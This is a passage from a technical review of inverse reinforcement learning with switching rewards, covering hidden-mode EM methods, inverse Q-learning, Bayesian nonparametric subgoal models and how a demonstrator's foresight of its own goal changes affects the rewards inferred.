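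Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on two simulated five-by-five grids, where each move succeeds with probability 0.85. In the first, one reward favours land and the other water, and both favour the destination. The demonstrator can switch in only two cells, from land to water with probability 0.7 and from water to land with probability 0.5. With up to 1,500 trajectories and separate matrices for each cell, the switching model's log-likelihood was close to that of the true model and well above that of clustering. The model estimated the rarer switches poorly, but this had little effect on its log-likelihood because few trajectories contained them.

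In the second grid, one reward leads to the destination and the other back to the start. At a barrier, a demonstrator heading for the destination turns back with probability 0.269. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through one of the barrier cells, and the fitted formula still gave nearly the correct switching probability at that cell. This was a fairly easy test because all the barriers had the same features, so the model could apply what it had learned at the others without extrapolating.

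For the Singapore taxis, the switching features were the taxi's speed and a constant. Drivers in the direct mode rarely left it, whatever their speed. Drivers in the detour mode tended to stay in it when moving slowly and switch to the direct mode when moving fast. The paper traces one trajectory in which a taxi is in detour mode on an uphill slip road and changes to the direct mode when it turns into the next road, where it can go faster. Speed and place change together here, so drivers may just behave differently on slip roads.

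### What the reviewers doubted

Several of the paper's published conference reviews question whether the setting needs a switching model. One reviewer thought that a single reward was bound to fail because the grids had too few features, and that it might succeed with a richer description of the states. Nguyen and colleagues agree that this happens in some cases, but reply that they designed the experiments for cases in which no single reward is enough. The experiments therefore show that the method can find switches that exist, but they can't show that taxi drivers switch.

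Another reviewer asked why the taxi's speed shouldn't be part of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues answered that a driver finds out the speed on a road only by driving on it, and so can't use speed to plan a route. The reviewer was persuaded, but a driver who knows the city presumably has some idea which roads are slow.

A third suggestion was to add the current reward to the state and treat the result as a partially observable decision process, for which IRL methods already exist. The reply was that these methods need an observation model (the probability of each observation given the hidden state), which the analyst can neither specify nor learn from the trajectories. A simpler objection is that the demonstrator in a partially observable decision process is uncertain about the state, whereas a driver normally knows where he is going and only the analyst has to guess.

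Reviewers also objected that Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the method by the same quantity it maximises, and suggested measuring the value of the resulting policy. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this measure requires the true rewards, which real data don't include. That is a good answer for the taxi data but not for the grid experiments, because they had written those rewards themselves.

Zhu and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that Nguyen and colleagues' method "is restricted to the case of linearly-solvable environments". A linearly solvable decision process has passive dynamics, the probabilities of moving from state to state when the agent does nothing. The agent acts by rescaling these probabilities and incurs a penalty for departing from them, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) sets out. Nguyen and colleagues use ordinary actions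 with ordinary transition probabilities and mention linearly solvable processes only as future work. In their reply to the reviewers, they describe such processes as a faster option that EM could also use. Their method does require rewards linear in the features, a fixed number of modes, and, in the version they tested, known transition probabilities.

### Getting a reward from a policy by linear equations

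Most of the computing time in Nguyen's method goes into solving decision problems, because the analyst has to repeatedly propose a reward and find its policy. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) instead work from an observed policy to a reward, using a procedure they call inverse action-value iteration.

It starts from the fact that the log-ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between the two action values. Part of that difference comes from what lies ahead. Subtracting the discounted future from the log-probability leaves

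η(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

and for any two actions in the same state, r(s, a) − r(s, b) = η(s, a) − η(s, b). With n actions, this gives n linear equations per state. If the process has an end, the analyst begins with the last decisions, where nothing lies ahead, and works backwards through the states once. Otherwise, the analyst repeats the calculation until the values settle.

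A walker follows a route with two junctions and turns left at each with probability 0.9. At the first junction, a left turn leads to the second and a right turn ends the route. Either turn at the second junction ends the route. The action values there differ by ln 9, about 2.2, and the rewards differ by the same amount because nothing follows. A common solver would return rewards of 1.1 for left and −1.1 for right. At the first junction, the action values also differ by 2.2, but with γ = 0.9, the discounted value of reaching the second junction accounts for 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of that, so the immediate rewards differ by only 1.21.

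The result depends on a convention, because rewards of 2.2 and 0 at the second junction would fit her turns there equally well. The prospect of reaching it would then be worth 1.98, and the rewards at the first junction would differ by 0.22 instead of 1.21. Kalweit and colleagues prove that the equations always have a solution, but their proof also shows that only n − 1 of the n equations are independent. This leaves one free number per state, which matches the count by Cao and colleagues. The claim by Kalweit and colleagues that the method can recover the true reward from enough data therefore holds only after someone has fixed that number for every state.

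They tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid with 50 scattered objects, using 1.7 million steps whose action frequencies exactly matched a Boltzmann policy. The expected value difference, which is how much true reward the inferred policy loses, was 0.09 for inverse action-value iteration after 1.8 minutes of computing and 11.58 for maximum entropy IRL, a widely used alternative, after about eight hours. The data favoured the new method because they satisfied its assumptions exactly. A neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL did better until there were more than 256 trajectories of eight steps each.

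Small samples cause problems because the method treats observed action frequencies as the true action probabilities. If the demonstrator never took some action in a state, that action's estimated log-probability is minus infinity. Kalweit and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny number to zero probabilities, but how bad the action looks then depends on the number chosen. Adding 0.001 gives a log-probability of −6.9, and adding 0.000001 gives −13.8.

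A second version, inverse Q-learning, does not need the transition probabilities. It goes through the recorded steps one at a time, updating its count of the actions taken in the current state and moving a running estimate of the action's discounted future towards the value of the next state. It then moves the reward towards the solution of the linear equations and updates the action value. Each estimate moves only a small fraction of the way, set by a learning rate, so chance outcomes average out. On the same grid, this took 21 minutes and lost 1.47 in value.

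### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues use this solver within EM and call the result hierarchical inverse Q-learning. They use inverse action-value iteration when they know the transition probabilities and inverse Q-learning when they don't, as in one of their experiments on mice. Each EM round runs the forward-backward pass, updates ρ and τ by the formulas above, and solves one reward problem per mode.

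Their algorithm includes each step in a mode's data at random, with a probability equal to the step's responsibility, whereas the derivation weights the step by its responsibility. The two are equivalent on average, but a single draw can lower the likelihood, so improvement in every round is no longer strictly guaranteed. Sheng and colleagues, from the same group, use the weights directly.

Because the rewards are so free, any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability can be reproduced by some reward. The best policy for a mode is therefore the weighted frequency of each action in each state. An analyst could run EM on those frequencies alone, calculate the rewards once at the end, and get the same likelihood. A high held-out log-likelihood therefore supports the modes and their policies but adds no evidence for the rewards themselves. The data constrain Nguyen's rewards more, because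 a handful of feature weights has to account for the choices on every road.

In the simulated grid where the demonstrator may turn back at barriers, Zhu and colleagues compared their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, with the drifting goal maps of Ashwood and colleagues. They fitted both with one and two rewards to samples of different sizes from the 1,024 trajectories, using five-fold cross-validation. Moves succeeded nine times in ten, and γ was 0.9. Only hierarchical inverse Q-learning improved much with a second reward. Its inferred probability that the demonstrator had turned back also followed the true probability over an episode. The drifting model overestimated this probability early on and underestimated it after the eighth step. Letting its weights drift faster made little difference.

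The simulation's abrupt switches favour Zhu's method, but it also scored higher when there was only one reward and therefore no switching. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to solving the linear equations exactly. Another likely reason is that their reward has a separate entry for each action in each of the 25 cells, 125 in all, while a goal map has only one entry per cell.

The results are more mixed for recovering the policies than for prediction. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning had an expected value difference of 5.58 for the policy that heads for the far corner and 6.39 for the one that turns back. With a well-chosen drift rate, the other method did clearly better on the first policy, at 2.97, but did badly on the second.

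The fitted model has one switching probability for the whole grid, although the true probability depends on barriers and on the eighth step. The model could still locate the switches because each switch is evident from the moves that follow it. Nguyen's method would have been the natural comparison, as it can represent the effect of barriers directly, but Zhu and colleagues didn't include it.

### Starting points and running time

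EM always climbs, but it may climb the wrong hill. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026), which fits a different hidden Markov model by the same algorithm, notes that the estimates only maximise the likelihood locally. The walker provides an extreme case. If the analyst starts by assuming that she turns left with probability 0.5 in both modes, her turns say nothing about her mode. Both modes then receive the same updated policy in every round, and EM never gets beyond the fit of a single reward. A start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 avoids this. (Starting with 0.4 and 0.6 leads to the same solution with the names of the modes exchanged.)

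*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (Yang and Balakrishnan, 2015) gives conditions under which the algorithm reaches the best solution, up to sampling error. In its worked example, two modes produce measurements with bell-shaped distributions. If the modes are far enough apart and the starting values are close enough to the truth, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. An analyst inferring unknown rewards can't tell whether the starting values are close enough, so the usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starting values.

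Nguyen and colleagues used 20 starts and kept the one with the highest value of J, which depends only on the data they fitted. Zhu and colleagues started each fit ten times, with the diagonal entries of the transition matrix close to 0.95, and kept the run with the highest log-likelihood on the test data. That makes the reported scores somewhat too high, because the test data were also used to choose the model. The effect may well be small with this much simulated data, but choosing the run on the training data would easily avoid it.

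Repeated starts multiply the computing time of a fit, most of which is spent on the rewards. With K modes, the forward-backward pass needs about K² multiplications per step of the record, or nine for three modes. Sheng and colleagues replace the Markov chain with a neural network that carries a memory of the trajectory, and they list needing only about K multiplications as an advantage. In their timings on a mouse maze with 127 locations and three modes, however, each round took 1.92 seconds, of which computing the responsibilities took 0.03 seconds and inverse action-value iteration took 0.60 seconds for each mode. The fit took about 140 rounds, or roughly five minutes. Even if a forward-backward pass took three times as long as their calculation of the responsibilities, it would add only about 3 percent to a round.

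## Finding subgoals when their number is unknown

EM needs to be given the number of modes in advance, but an observer of the walker does not know whether she has two goals or five. One remedy is to fit the model with one mode, then two, then three, and compare the results. Another is to put a prior distribution on the number of modes and infer it with the other unknowns. Choi and Kim do this for whole trajectories, as does *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with neural-network rewards. Applying the same prior to single steps can divide one trajectory into segments.

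### A seating rule for goals

The usual prior is the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of spreading probability across an unlimited list of possibilities. It is easiest to understand through the Chinese restaurant process, which assigns the steps of a record to goals as if they were customers choosing tables in a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new step joins an existing goal with a probability proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, or starts a new goal with a probability proportional to a constant η.

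If η = 1 and the walker's record already has three steps labelled "shop" and two labelled "park", the next step has the goal "shop" with probability 3/6, "park" with probability 2/6, and a new goal with probability 1/6. Goals that already have more steps are more likely to gain the next one, so a few goals end up with most of the steps. With η = 1, the expected number of goals is 2.9 after 10 steps, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000.

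The probability of a seating plan depends only on how many customers sit at each table, not on the order in which they arrived. This property, called exchangeability, simplifies computation because an algorithm can treat any customer as the last to arrive.

Gibbs sampling uses this to explore the possible labellings. It removes one step's label, keeps the others, and draws a new label with probability proportional to the label's seating weight times the probability of the observed action under that goal. Suppose the sixth step was a right turn, which the walker makes with probability 0.1 on the way to the shop, 0.9 on the way to the park, and 0.5 on average for a new goal that could lie anywhere.

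| Label | Seating weight | Probability of a right turn | Product | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Park | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| New goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

After redrawing every label, the algorithm redraws each table's goal, then repeats both steps. If a table holds two right turns and one left turn, the probability of those turns is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the goal is the park and 0.009 if it is the shop, so the algorithm picks the park nine times in ten (if those are the only candidates). A goal disappears when its only remaining step moves to another table, and a new goal appears when a step opens a new table. After many rounds, the share of rounds with exactly three goals estimates the probability that there are three.

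### One rewarded cell at a time

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) combines this sampler with a very simple reward. Each table has a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward, and every other state has zero reward. At each step, the demonstrator picks a subgoal and chooses an action from a Boltzmann policy for it.

Michini and How chose one-state rewards partly for computational reasons. A single reward that explains a complicated task needs many parameters, whereas one-state rewards form a finite list. Michini and How shorten the list further by allowing only states that the demonstrator visited, which assumes that it reached each of its subgoals. The algorithm can then solve the decision problem once for each visited state before sampling starts, rather than in every round.

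(The printed formula for redrawing a subgoal adds up the probabilities of the steps at its table. They should be multiplied, as in the example above and in the paper's own formula for the whole model.)

The method was tested in a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In one experiment, the simulated demonstrator visits three subgoals in turn. The sampler found all three locations, and its predictions stopped improving after about 40 rounds. After 100 rounds, the labels had still not settled for steps that would have made sense on the way to more than one subgoal.

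In another experiment, Michini and How generated five demonstrations of 15 actions each from a single reward, a weighted sum of the distances to six points. The subgoal method matched the demonstrator's actions about as well as three established algorithms that look for one reward, so it lost little accuracy when the behaviour had no subgoals. It took 15.3 seconds to prepare and 0.21 seconds per round, while the two faster established algorithms needed almost no preparation but more than a second per round. These two and the subgoal method had all converged by 20 rounds, which took about 20 seconds in total for the subgoal method and 24 and 33 seconds for the other two. None of the code was optimised, so the exact times mean little.

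Only the last experiment is relevant to switching. In it, the demonstrator leaves a starting cell, passes through three others and returns to the start. The three single-reward algorithms never learned to match its actions, but the subgoal method recovered all four locations.

This experiment is weaker evidence for several rewards than it appears. The rival algorithms could use only rewards that depend on the cell, not on the action. A loop that doesn't cross itself calls for just one action in nearly every cell, so by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, a single reward with a separate entry for each action in each cell could reproduce it almost exactly. That reward would need hundreds of entries, whereas the subgoal method needs four cells. The experiment therefore supports subgoals as a compact description of the behaviour, but it would support them equally if the demonstrator had one fixed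 plan to walk in a circle. The algorithms were also all scored on the same steps they had learned from.

### Slips that look like changes of mind

The seating rule does not depend on the order of the labels, so shop, shop, shop, park, park, park has the same probability as shop, park, shop, park, shop, park. This amounts to redrawing the goal at every step, and modes then cannot be identified from any amount of data if the rewards are unrestricted. Michini and How's method still finds subgoals because it restricts each reward to a single cell. No single rewarded cell would draw a demonstrator towards one corner of the grid from some positions and towards another corner from others, so the method needs two.

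However, the seating rule confuses noise with a change of goal, an objection that Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) raise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*. Suppose the walker makes one right turn during a long run of left turns, and both goals are equally common in the rest of her record. The seating rule then gives a probability of 0.9 that she was heading for the park at that junction. In a hidden Markov model, she would have to switch goals twice to head for the park at just one junction, so the probability is only 0.41 with a switching probability of 0.2, and 0.03 with a switching probability of 0.05. Over 100 junctions on the way to the shop, she would turn right by mistake about ten times. If the analyst used the seating rule to label each junction with its more probable goal, the labels would show about 18 changes of goal, even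 though she was heading for the shop throughout.

The same flaw also makes predictions less accurate. If 70 percent of the recorded steps belong to the shop, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to her heading for the shop at every new junction, including one at the park gates. Michini and colleagues later added a procedure that orders the subgoals after the sampler has found them, but Šošić and colleagues point out that this is too late to improve the labels.

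One way to restore the order of subgoals is to cluster whole plans instead of individual steps. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (2015), which is about how people interpret others' actions, assigns each complete trajectory to a cluster that has its own ordered sequence of subgoals. This suits repeated trips along similar routes, but for a single long recording, the prior has to make goals persist from step to step.

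### Making goals last

A hidden Markov model with an unlimited number of modes needs an unlimited transition matrix. If each row came from its own Dirichlet process, no two modes would lead to the same successors. The hierarchical Dirichlet process solves this by drawing one list of weights w for all the modes, then drawing each row as a variation on w. A constant α controls how closely the rows follow w.

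Staying in a mode gets no special treatment here, so the chance of remaining in the park mode is, on average, the same as the chance of entering it from anywhere else. Models fitted with this prior often switch unrealistically fast, as *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) notes. The sticky version, which *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2010) applies to systems that alternate between several laws of motion, adds a weight κ to staying. The expected probability of moving from mode m to mode m′ becomes

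α/(α + κ) × w(m′) + κ/(α + κ) × [1 if m′ = m, otherwise 0]

For a mode with w = 0.3, the expected probability of staying is 0.3 if κ = 0, and a mode that stays with that probability lasts 1.4 steps on average. With α = 2 and κ = 18, the expected probability rises to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93, and the average duration at that probability is about 14 steps. These are only prior expectations, and the data in a long record can outweigh them.

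However, it does not change the shape of the distribution of segment lengths. As in any Markov chain, the most common segment length is one step, and in a mode whose segments average 14 steps, about half last ten steps or fewer. A task such as grasping a cup, which nearly always takes about the same time, doesn't fit this pattern.

According to Šošić and colleagues, Surana and Srivastava (2014) took an existing hidden Markov method for segmenting demonstrations and put a decision process inside each mode. They call the result a switched Markov decision process. It is the same as the hidden-mode decision process, here with a sticky prior over an unlimited number of modes. *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, a report to the US Air Force by Surana and Tannenbaum (2015), describes how it performed in a simulated surveillance task.

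In that simulation, agents walk between buildings on a city grid. Their reward is a weighted sum of four maps: one penalises walking into buildings, and the other three favour destinations A, B and C. The demonstrating agents switch between destinations, but once they choose B, they very probably stick with it. Over 5,000 rounds of sampling, the method found three clusters of reward weights that matched the three destinations, and the number of steps assigned the wrong mode fell to a low level. Bayesian IRL with a single reward moved around the space of weights or got stuck, because no single set of weights explained the data well.

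Surana and Tannenbaum also used the fitted models to predict the path of an agent that was disguising its destination by switching. The switching model detected this pattern early and predicted the rest of the route correctly, while the single-reward model's forecast kept changing.

The comparison is uneven because the data contained switches and the only competitor could not represent them. It also does not show the effect of the sticky prior itself, which would require a comparison with κ = 0 or with EM using three modes.

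A simpler variant keeps the persistence but fixes the number of modes. *Markov Decision Process for MOOC users behavioral inference* (2019) models how people move through online courses. It gives every transition a prior weight of a and adds 1 to the weight for staying in the same mode. With three modes, the expected probability of staying is (a + 1)/(3a + 1), which is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.85 for a = 0.1. So a determines whether the extra weight produces a mild or a strong preference for staying.

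### Skills that some demonstrations share

The switched model gives all trajectories the same transition matrix, which is awkward if walkers share only some of their goals. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) extended it with a beta process, which lets each demonstration use its own subset of a shared, unlimited list of skills, each with a reward.

The beta process has a rule much like the seating rule, except that each customer (a demonstration) can choose several dishes (skills) instead of one table. In its simplest form, if three of the first four demonstrations used a skill, the fifth includes it with probability 3/5. The fifth may also add a few new skills, but such additions become rarer as demonstrations accumulate. Within a demonstration, the modes follow a Markov chain over the chosen skills.

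Šošić and colleagues note that the drawback is computing time, because every round of Gibbs sampling requires several rounds of IRL. They kept Michini and How's one-cell subgoals, which avoid this extra computation, and changed the seating rule.

### Subgoals tied to a time or a place

In the version by Šošić and colleagues, customers choose other customers instead of tables. Each step links either to one other step, with a probability that falls as the time between them grows, or to itself, with a weight ν. Steps connected by a chain of links share a subgoal. A lone right turn is likely to link to a neighbouring step, and so to share its subgoal unless the evidence against this is strong.

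The faster the link probability falls with distance, the shorter segments tend to be. Suppose that each step links with equal probability to any other step up to a certain distance away. If that distance is one step, a clean break, which no link crosses, occurs on average every 4 steps. If it is five steps, clean breaks occur on average every 44 steps. Allowing self-links with a weight of 5, against 1 for each of the ten neighbours, reduces that to every 10 steps. An analyst therefore has to choose the distance carefully, and Šošić and colleagues suggest scaling it to the duration of the task. They also suggest adding a small constant to the link probabilities so that distant segments can share a subgoal.

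Redrawing one link can move a whole block of steps to another subgoal at once. The original sampler moves steps one at a time, so it may have to pass through many unlikely labellings to move the same block.

Another version assigns subgoals to states. It links states that are near each other, meaning that a demonstrator heading from one to the other would get there in few steps. Every visit to a state then has the same subgoal, and segments have no typical length because a subgoal lasts as long as the demonstrator stays among states that share it. This version can extend its labels to states that nobody visited. But it cannot describe the villager, who walks the same lane to the well and back home, so half of her steps would count as mistakes.

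Šošić and colleagues also found a problem with using the Boltzmann policy to locate subgoals. In a corridor with a reward of 10 at one end and γ = 0.9, a move towards the reward from five steps away is worth 1.12 more than a move away from it, so a Boltzmann demonstrator makes the right move with probability 0.75. Fifty steps away, the difference is 0.01 and the demonstrator moves almost at random. Somebody who walks straight towards a distant goal therefore seems to be heading for something close by. The policy also biases the inferred subgoals towards corners and edges, because a demonstrator held in place by walls would collect the reward there repeatedly.

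They replace each action value with its position between the worst and the best action in that state:

[Q(s, a) − min Q(s, ·)] / [max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)]

With a factor of ln 9 in front, the best action is nine times as probable as the worst, however far away the goal is. The size of the reward no longer matters either. In the grid examples, this moved the likely subgoals away from the walls and spread them along the direction of travel, beyond the end of the recording. The drawback is that the demonstrator appears just as decisive when the choice hardly matters.

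They report that their models beat the original subgoal method and other IRL methods on every task they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many states rather than concentrated in subgoals.

### Cutting first and inferring rewards afterwards

In all of these models, the labels and the rewards influence each other during fitting. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for the boundaries first. It slides a short window along each recording of a robot and groups the windows with a mixture of Gaussians, using a Dirichlet process to infer the number of groups. If neighbouring windows fall into different groups, the motion has changed, for instance because the robot has touched an object. A second clustering keeps the places where such changes occur consistently across demonstrations, and these places become the ordered subgoals.

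The method then expands the state to include a list of the subgoals already reached, and runs ordinary IRL. Like the villager's full or empty bucket, the list allows a sequence of goals to be written as one fixed reward on a larger state. The approach works for parking a car, where pulling up always comes before backing in. It can't handle a demonstrator who changes her mind or takes the subgoals in a different order.

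In a parallel-parking simulation, a learner trained on these rewards reached an 80 percent success rate in 32 percent fewer steps than one trained on rewards from maximum entropy IRL. When the learner could not observe the car's velocity, it reached 80 percent only with the segmented rewards. Krishnan and colleagues later developed a sequential windowed version. *Show me what you want* (2023) reports that robots used it to learn parallel parking and surgical cutting along a line, and that they could cope with new starting positions. These are good results for training robots, but they don't test whether the segment boundaries coincide with changes in what the demonstrator wanted.

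Changes in motion may not always coincide with changes in goal. A driver who brakes for a bend changes her motion but not her goal. A walker who decides to go to the park instead of the shop may keep the same pace and direction for several streets. Segmentation will also usually miss a segment much shorter than the window. The IRL stage receives only the finished boundaries, so nothing learned there can correct them.

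Recent work still separates the two problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) starts from cut points supplied by the analyst and fits a separate reward to each segment. The solver looks for a reward that makes the observed action the best in every visited state, by as wide a margin as possible, while a penalty keeps the reward at zero in most states. The problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions and the solver needs no random restarts. On a 16-by-16 grid with one reward, the solver took 1.65 seconds, and the resulting policy agreed with the true policy in 94 percent of the cells.

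Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker's example of changing goals is a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid, where the reward reappears somewhere else each time the snake catches it. They supply the true cut points between segments, and for real data they suggest change-point detection or a model with hidden modes. Without the cuts, the requirements of different segments conflict and the solver tends to return a reward of zero everywhere. Their method therefore speeds up the step after segmentation. It also estimates a goal afresh each time it recurs, whereas a switching model would pool the segments that share a goal.

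### How many modes?

With a Dirichlet process, the analyst chooses η, or α and κ, instead of the number of modes, and the effects of these parameters are harder to picture. The expected number of goals under the seating rule also keeps growing with the length of the record, so a longer recording of the same two-goal walker tends to produce a few extra goals with a handful of steps each. It makes sense to ignore very small clusters and to repeat the fit with several values of η. If the inferred number of goals moves from three to six across these fits, the prior is determining the result.

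Held-out log-likelihood provides a check on the number of modes that doesn't depend on the prior. The analyst fits one mode, then two, and so on, and stops when predictions for new trajectories no longer improve. For the walker, a single reward scores −0.69 per turn and the correct two-mode model scores about −0.61. Over 1,000 turns, this difference makes the data e⁸¹ times as probable under the two-mode model. Adding a third mode should not improve the score further.

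With real demonstrators, the curve often flattens less clearly. If segments have a typical length, or some people switch more often than others, extra modes can improve predictions by capturing those patterns. Choosing the number of modes by score then gives more modes than the demonstrator has goals.

The number of subgoals inferred also depends on what form the reward can take. A demonstrator who walks around a puddle has one goal if the reward can include a penalty for puddles, but the same detour may require two or three subgoals if each must be a single cell. Three modes inferred by Surana and Tannenbaum's method are therefore not equivalent to three inferred by Michini and How's.

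That leaves many analysts to pick the number at which every mode has an obvious name. One-cell subgoals are particularly easy to interpret because an analyst can mark them on a map. But people are good at finding names, and an analyst can easily label a cluster of slips near a bench "resting". A better test is to fit two halves of the data separately and check whether the same subgoals appear in both, or to compare the modes with data the fit did not use, such as whether the walker's supposed trips to the shop end with a purchase.

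## Whether the demonstrator foresees its own changes of goal

A model with several modes has to specify what the demonstrator expects to happen once the current mode ends. Suppose the walker is heading for the shop and at each junction has a one-in-five chance of deciding to go to the park instead. She may plan her route as if she will always want to go to the shop, or she may allow for the chance of changing her mind. Most papers on switching rewards assume, without discussing it, that the demonstrator plans as if the current goal will last, although the choice between these assumptions can change the inferred rewards by a large factor.

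### Two value equations

A naive demonstrator plans as if the current mode will last for ever. The value of action a in state s and mode m is then

Q(s, m, a) = r(s, m, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, m)

A foreseeing demonstrator averages over the modes it may be in at the next step:

Q(s, m, a) = r(s, m, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ τ(m′ | m) V(s′, m′)

The first sum is over the next states and the second over the next modes. As before, V is the largest action value, or a smoothed version of it.

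Under the naive equation, each mode has a separate decision problem that doesn't depend on the transition matrix τ or the rewards of the other modes. Under the foreseeing equation, the mode is part of the demonstrator's state, like whether the villager's bucket is full or empty, but the analyst can't see the mode. The naive demonstrator switches modes as often as the foreseeing one but never expects to.

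In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, Zhu and colleagues compute each mode's action values from that mode's reward alone, and use the transition matrix only to estimate which mode was active. Ke and colleagues also solve a separate problem for each mode, even though they let the switching probability depend on where the animal is. In their simulated grid, a demonstrator in water mode gets one reward for entering the water cell and another for leaving it, so its best plan under the naive equation is to step in and out forever. It rarely does this, because visiting the water makes a switch to home mode likely, but it plans without taking that switch into account.

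Ashwood and colleagues have drifting rewards instead of modes, and their demonstrator plans at each moment as if the current reward were permanent. To add foresight, the value at time t would have to continue with the value function for time t + 1. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula of this kind:

r_t(s, a) = ln π_t(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) + V_t(s)

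This demonstrator knows the whole schedule of future rewards, which is plausible for somebody following a timetable but less so for a mouse.

The simpler assumption, that the demonstrator plans using only its current reward, is partly defensible. Ashwood and colleagues assume that the weights on their goal maps follow a random walk, and the best forecast of a random walk is its present value. A demonstrator who believed this and had to commit to a fixed plan would be right to use its current reward. It would miss only the benefit of being able to revise the plan later. But in their simulation, the weight on home overtakes the weight on water at about the same point in every run, so a demonstrator with experience of many runs could learn to set off for home early.

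The justification for the random walk is that thirst, hunger and fatigue vary slowly compared with individual decisions. For planning, they must vary slowly compared with how far ahead the animal looks. With γ = 0.95, a payoff 13 steps away still counts for about half its value, so a reward that changes substantially within 13 steps isn't slow enough.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for naivety. In their model, switches depend on conditions such as a toll or the speed of traffic, which the driver observes only on reaching the road. They argue that a driver who doesn't know these conditions or their distribution in advance can't plan for the switches, and instead prepares one policy for each reward and changes between them on the way. This is reasonable for a toll introduced that morning. But a regular commuter can foresee a change of route without knowing that day's traffic, because the foreseeing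 equation requires only the average chance of a switch on each road. The argument also doesn't apply to their first grid, where the switching probabilities are fixed and the demonstrator could learn them.

Econometric models of forward-looking choice usually assume that the person knows how her hidden state tends to change and plans accordingly. This assumption makes estimation harder, because her choices in one mode then depend on the rewards in all the others.

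### A site five steps away

Suppose a site five steps away gives the walker a reward of 1 if she is still in the same mode when she arrives, and 0 otherwise. She stays in her mode with probability 0.8 at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Setting out for the site does not affect anything that happens after the mode ends.

A naive walker values the trip at 0.95⁵ = 0.77. A foreseeing walker also accounts for the chance that her mode will not switch during the five steps, which is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. She therefore values the trip at (0.95 × 0.8)⁵ = 0.25. If each could take 0.5 immediately instead, then under the Boltzmann policy the naive walker would choose the site with probability 0.57 and the foreseeing walker with probability 0.44.

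An analyst who wrongly assumes that the foreseeing walker is naive will underestimate the reward at a site worth 1. The walker values the site at 0.25, and the naive equation gives a value of 0.77 times the reward, so the analyst infers a reward of 0.25/0.77, or 0.33. Wrongly assuming that a naive walker is foreseeing would make the reward appear about three times too large.

| Steps to the site | Naive value | Foreseeing value | Inferred reward if the analyst wrongly assumes naivety |
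|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The error grows with distance, so if two equally rewarding sites are two and ten steps away, the analyst would conclude that the nearer one is worth six times as much. An error that was the same at every distance would be fairly harmless, because the size of the rewards already depends on the noise scale.

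The foreseeing walker behaves exactly like a naive walker who discounts the future more heavily. Let p be the probability that the mode ends at each step, and C the value of what follows, which by assumption is the same whatever she does. The foreseeing equation becomes

Q(s, m, a) = r(s, m, a) + γ(1 − p) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, m) + γpC

The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels when the walker compares them. This leaves the naive equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − p), which is 0.76 here instead of 0.95. An analyst who assumed naivety but used 0.76 would infer the correct reward of 1. The analyst's only mistake would be to call the walker impatient when she expects to change her mind.

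This makes the usual practice somewhat safer when the analyst tunes the discount factor to the data. Ashwood and colleagues choose theirs by held-out log-likelihood, so a lower value could account for some of the animal's foresight. However, a single discount factor can't do this for modes of different lengths. With γ = 0.95, a mode that ends with probability 0.05 at each step has an effective discount factor of 0.90, and one that ends with probability 0.4 has 0.57. A separate discount factor for each mode would fix this, but discount factors are hard to identify from behaviour.

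The equivalence also fails if the demonstrator's actions affect when the mode ends. If one drink ends a mouse's thirst, a naive mouse expects to collect the water reward at every step after it reaches the port, while a mouse that foresees the change expects to collect it only once. With γ = 0.95, an endless series of drinks is worth 20 times as much as the first one. An analyst who assumes that a foreseeing mouse is naive and is rewarded at every step at the port could infer a water reward 20 times too small, even if the mouse never gives up on the way there.

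### The same fit with different rewards

A better fit to the data can't show which assumption is right if the reward has a separate entry for every action in every state and mode, as in hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The state and the mode together form the state of an ordinary decision process, so by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, some set of rewards makes a foreseeing demonstrator follow the fitted policies. A naive demonstrator would follow the same policies under another set of rewards. The two explanations have identical responsibilities, transition matrices and held-out log-likelihoods, and differ only in their rewards.

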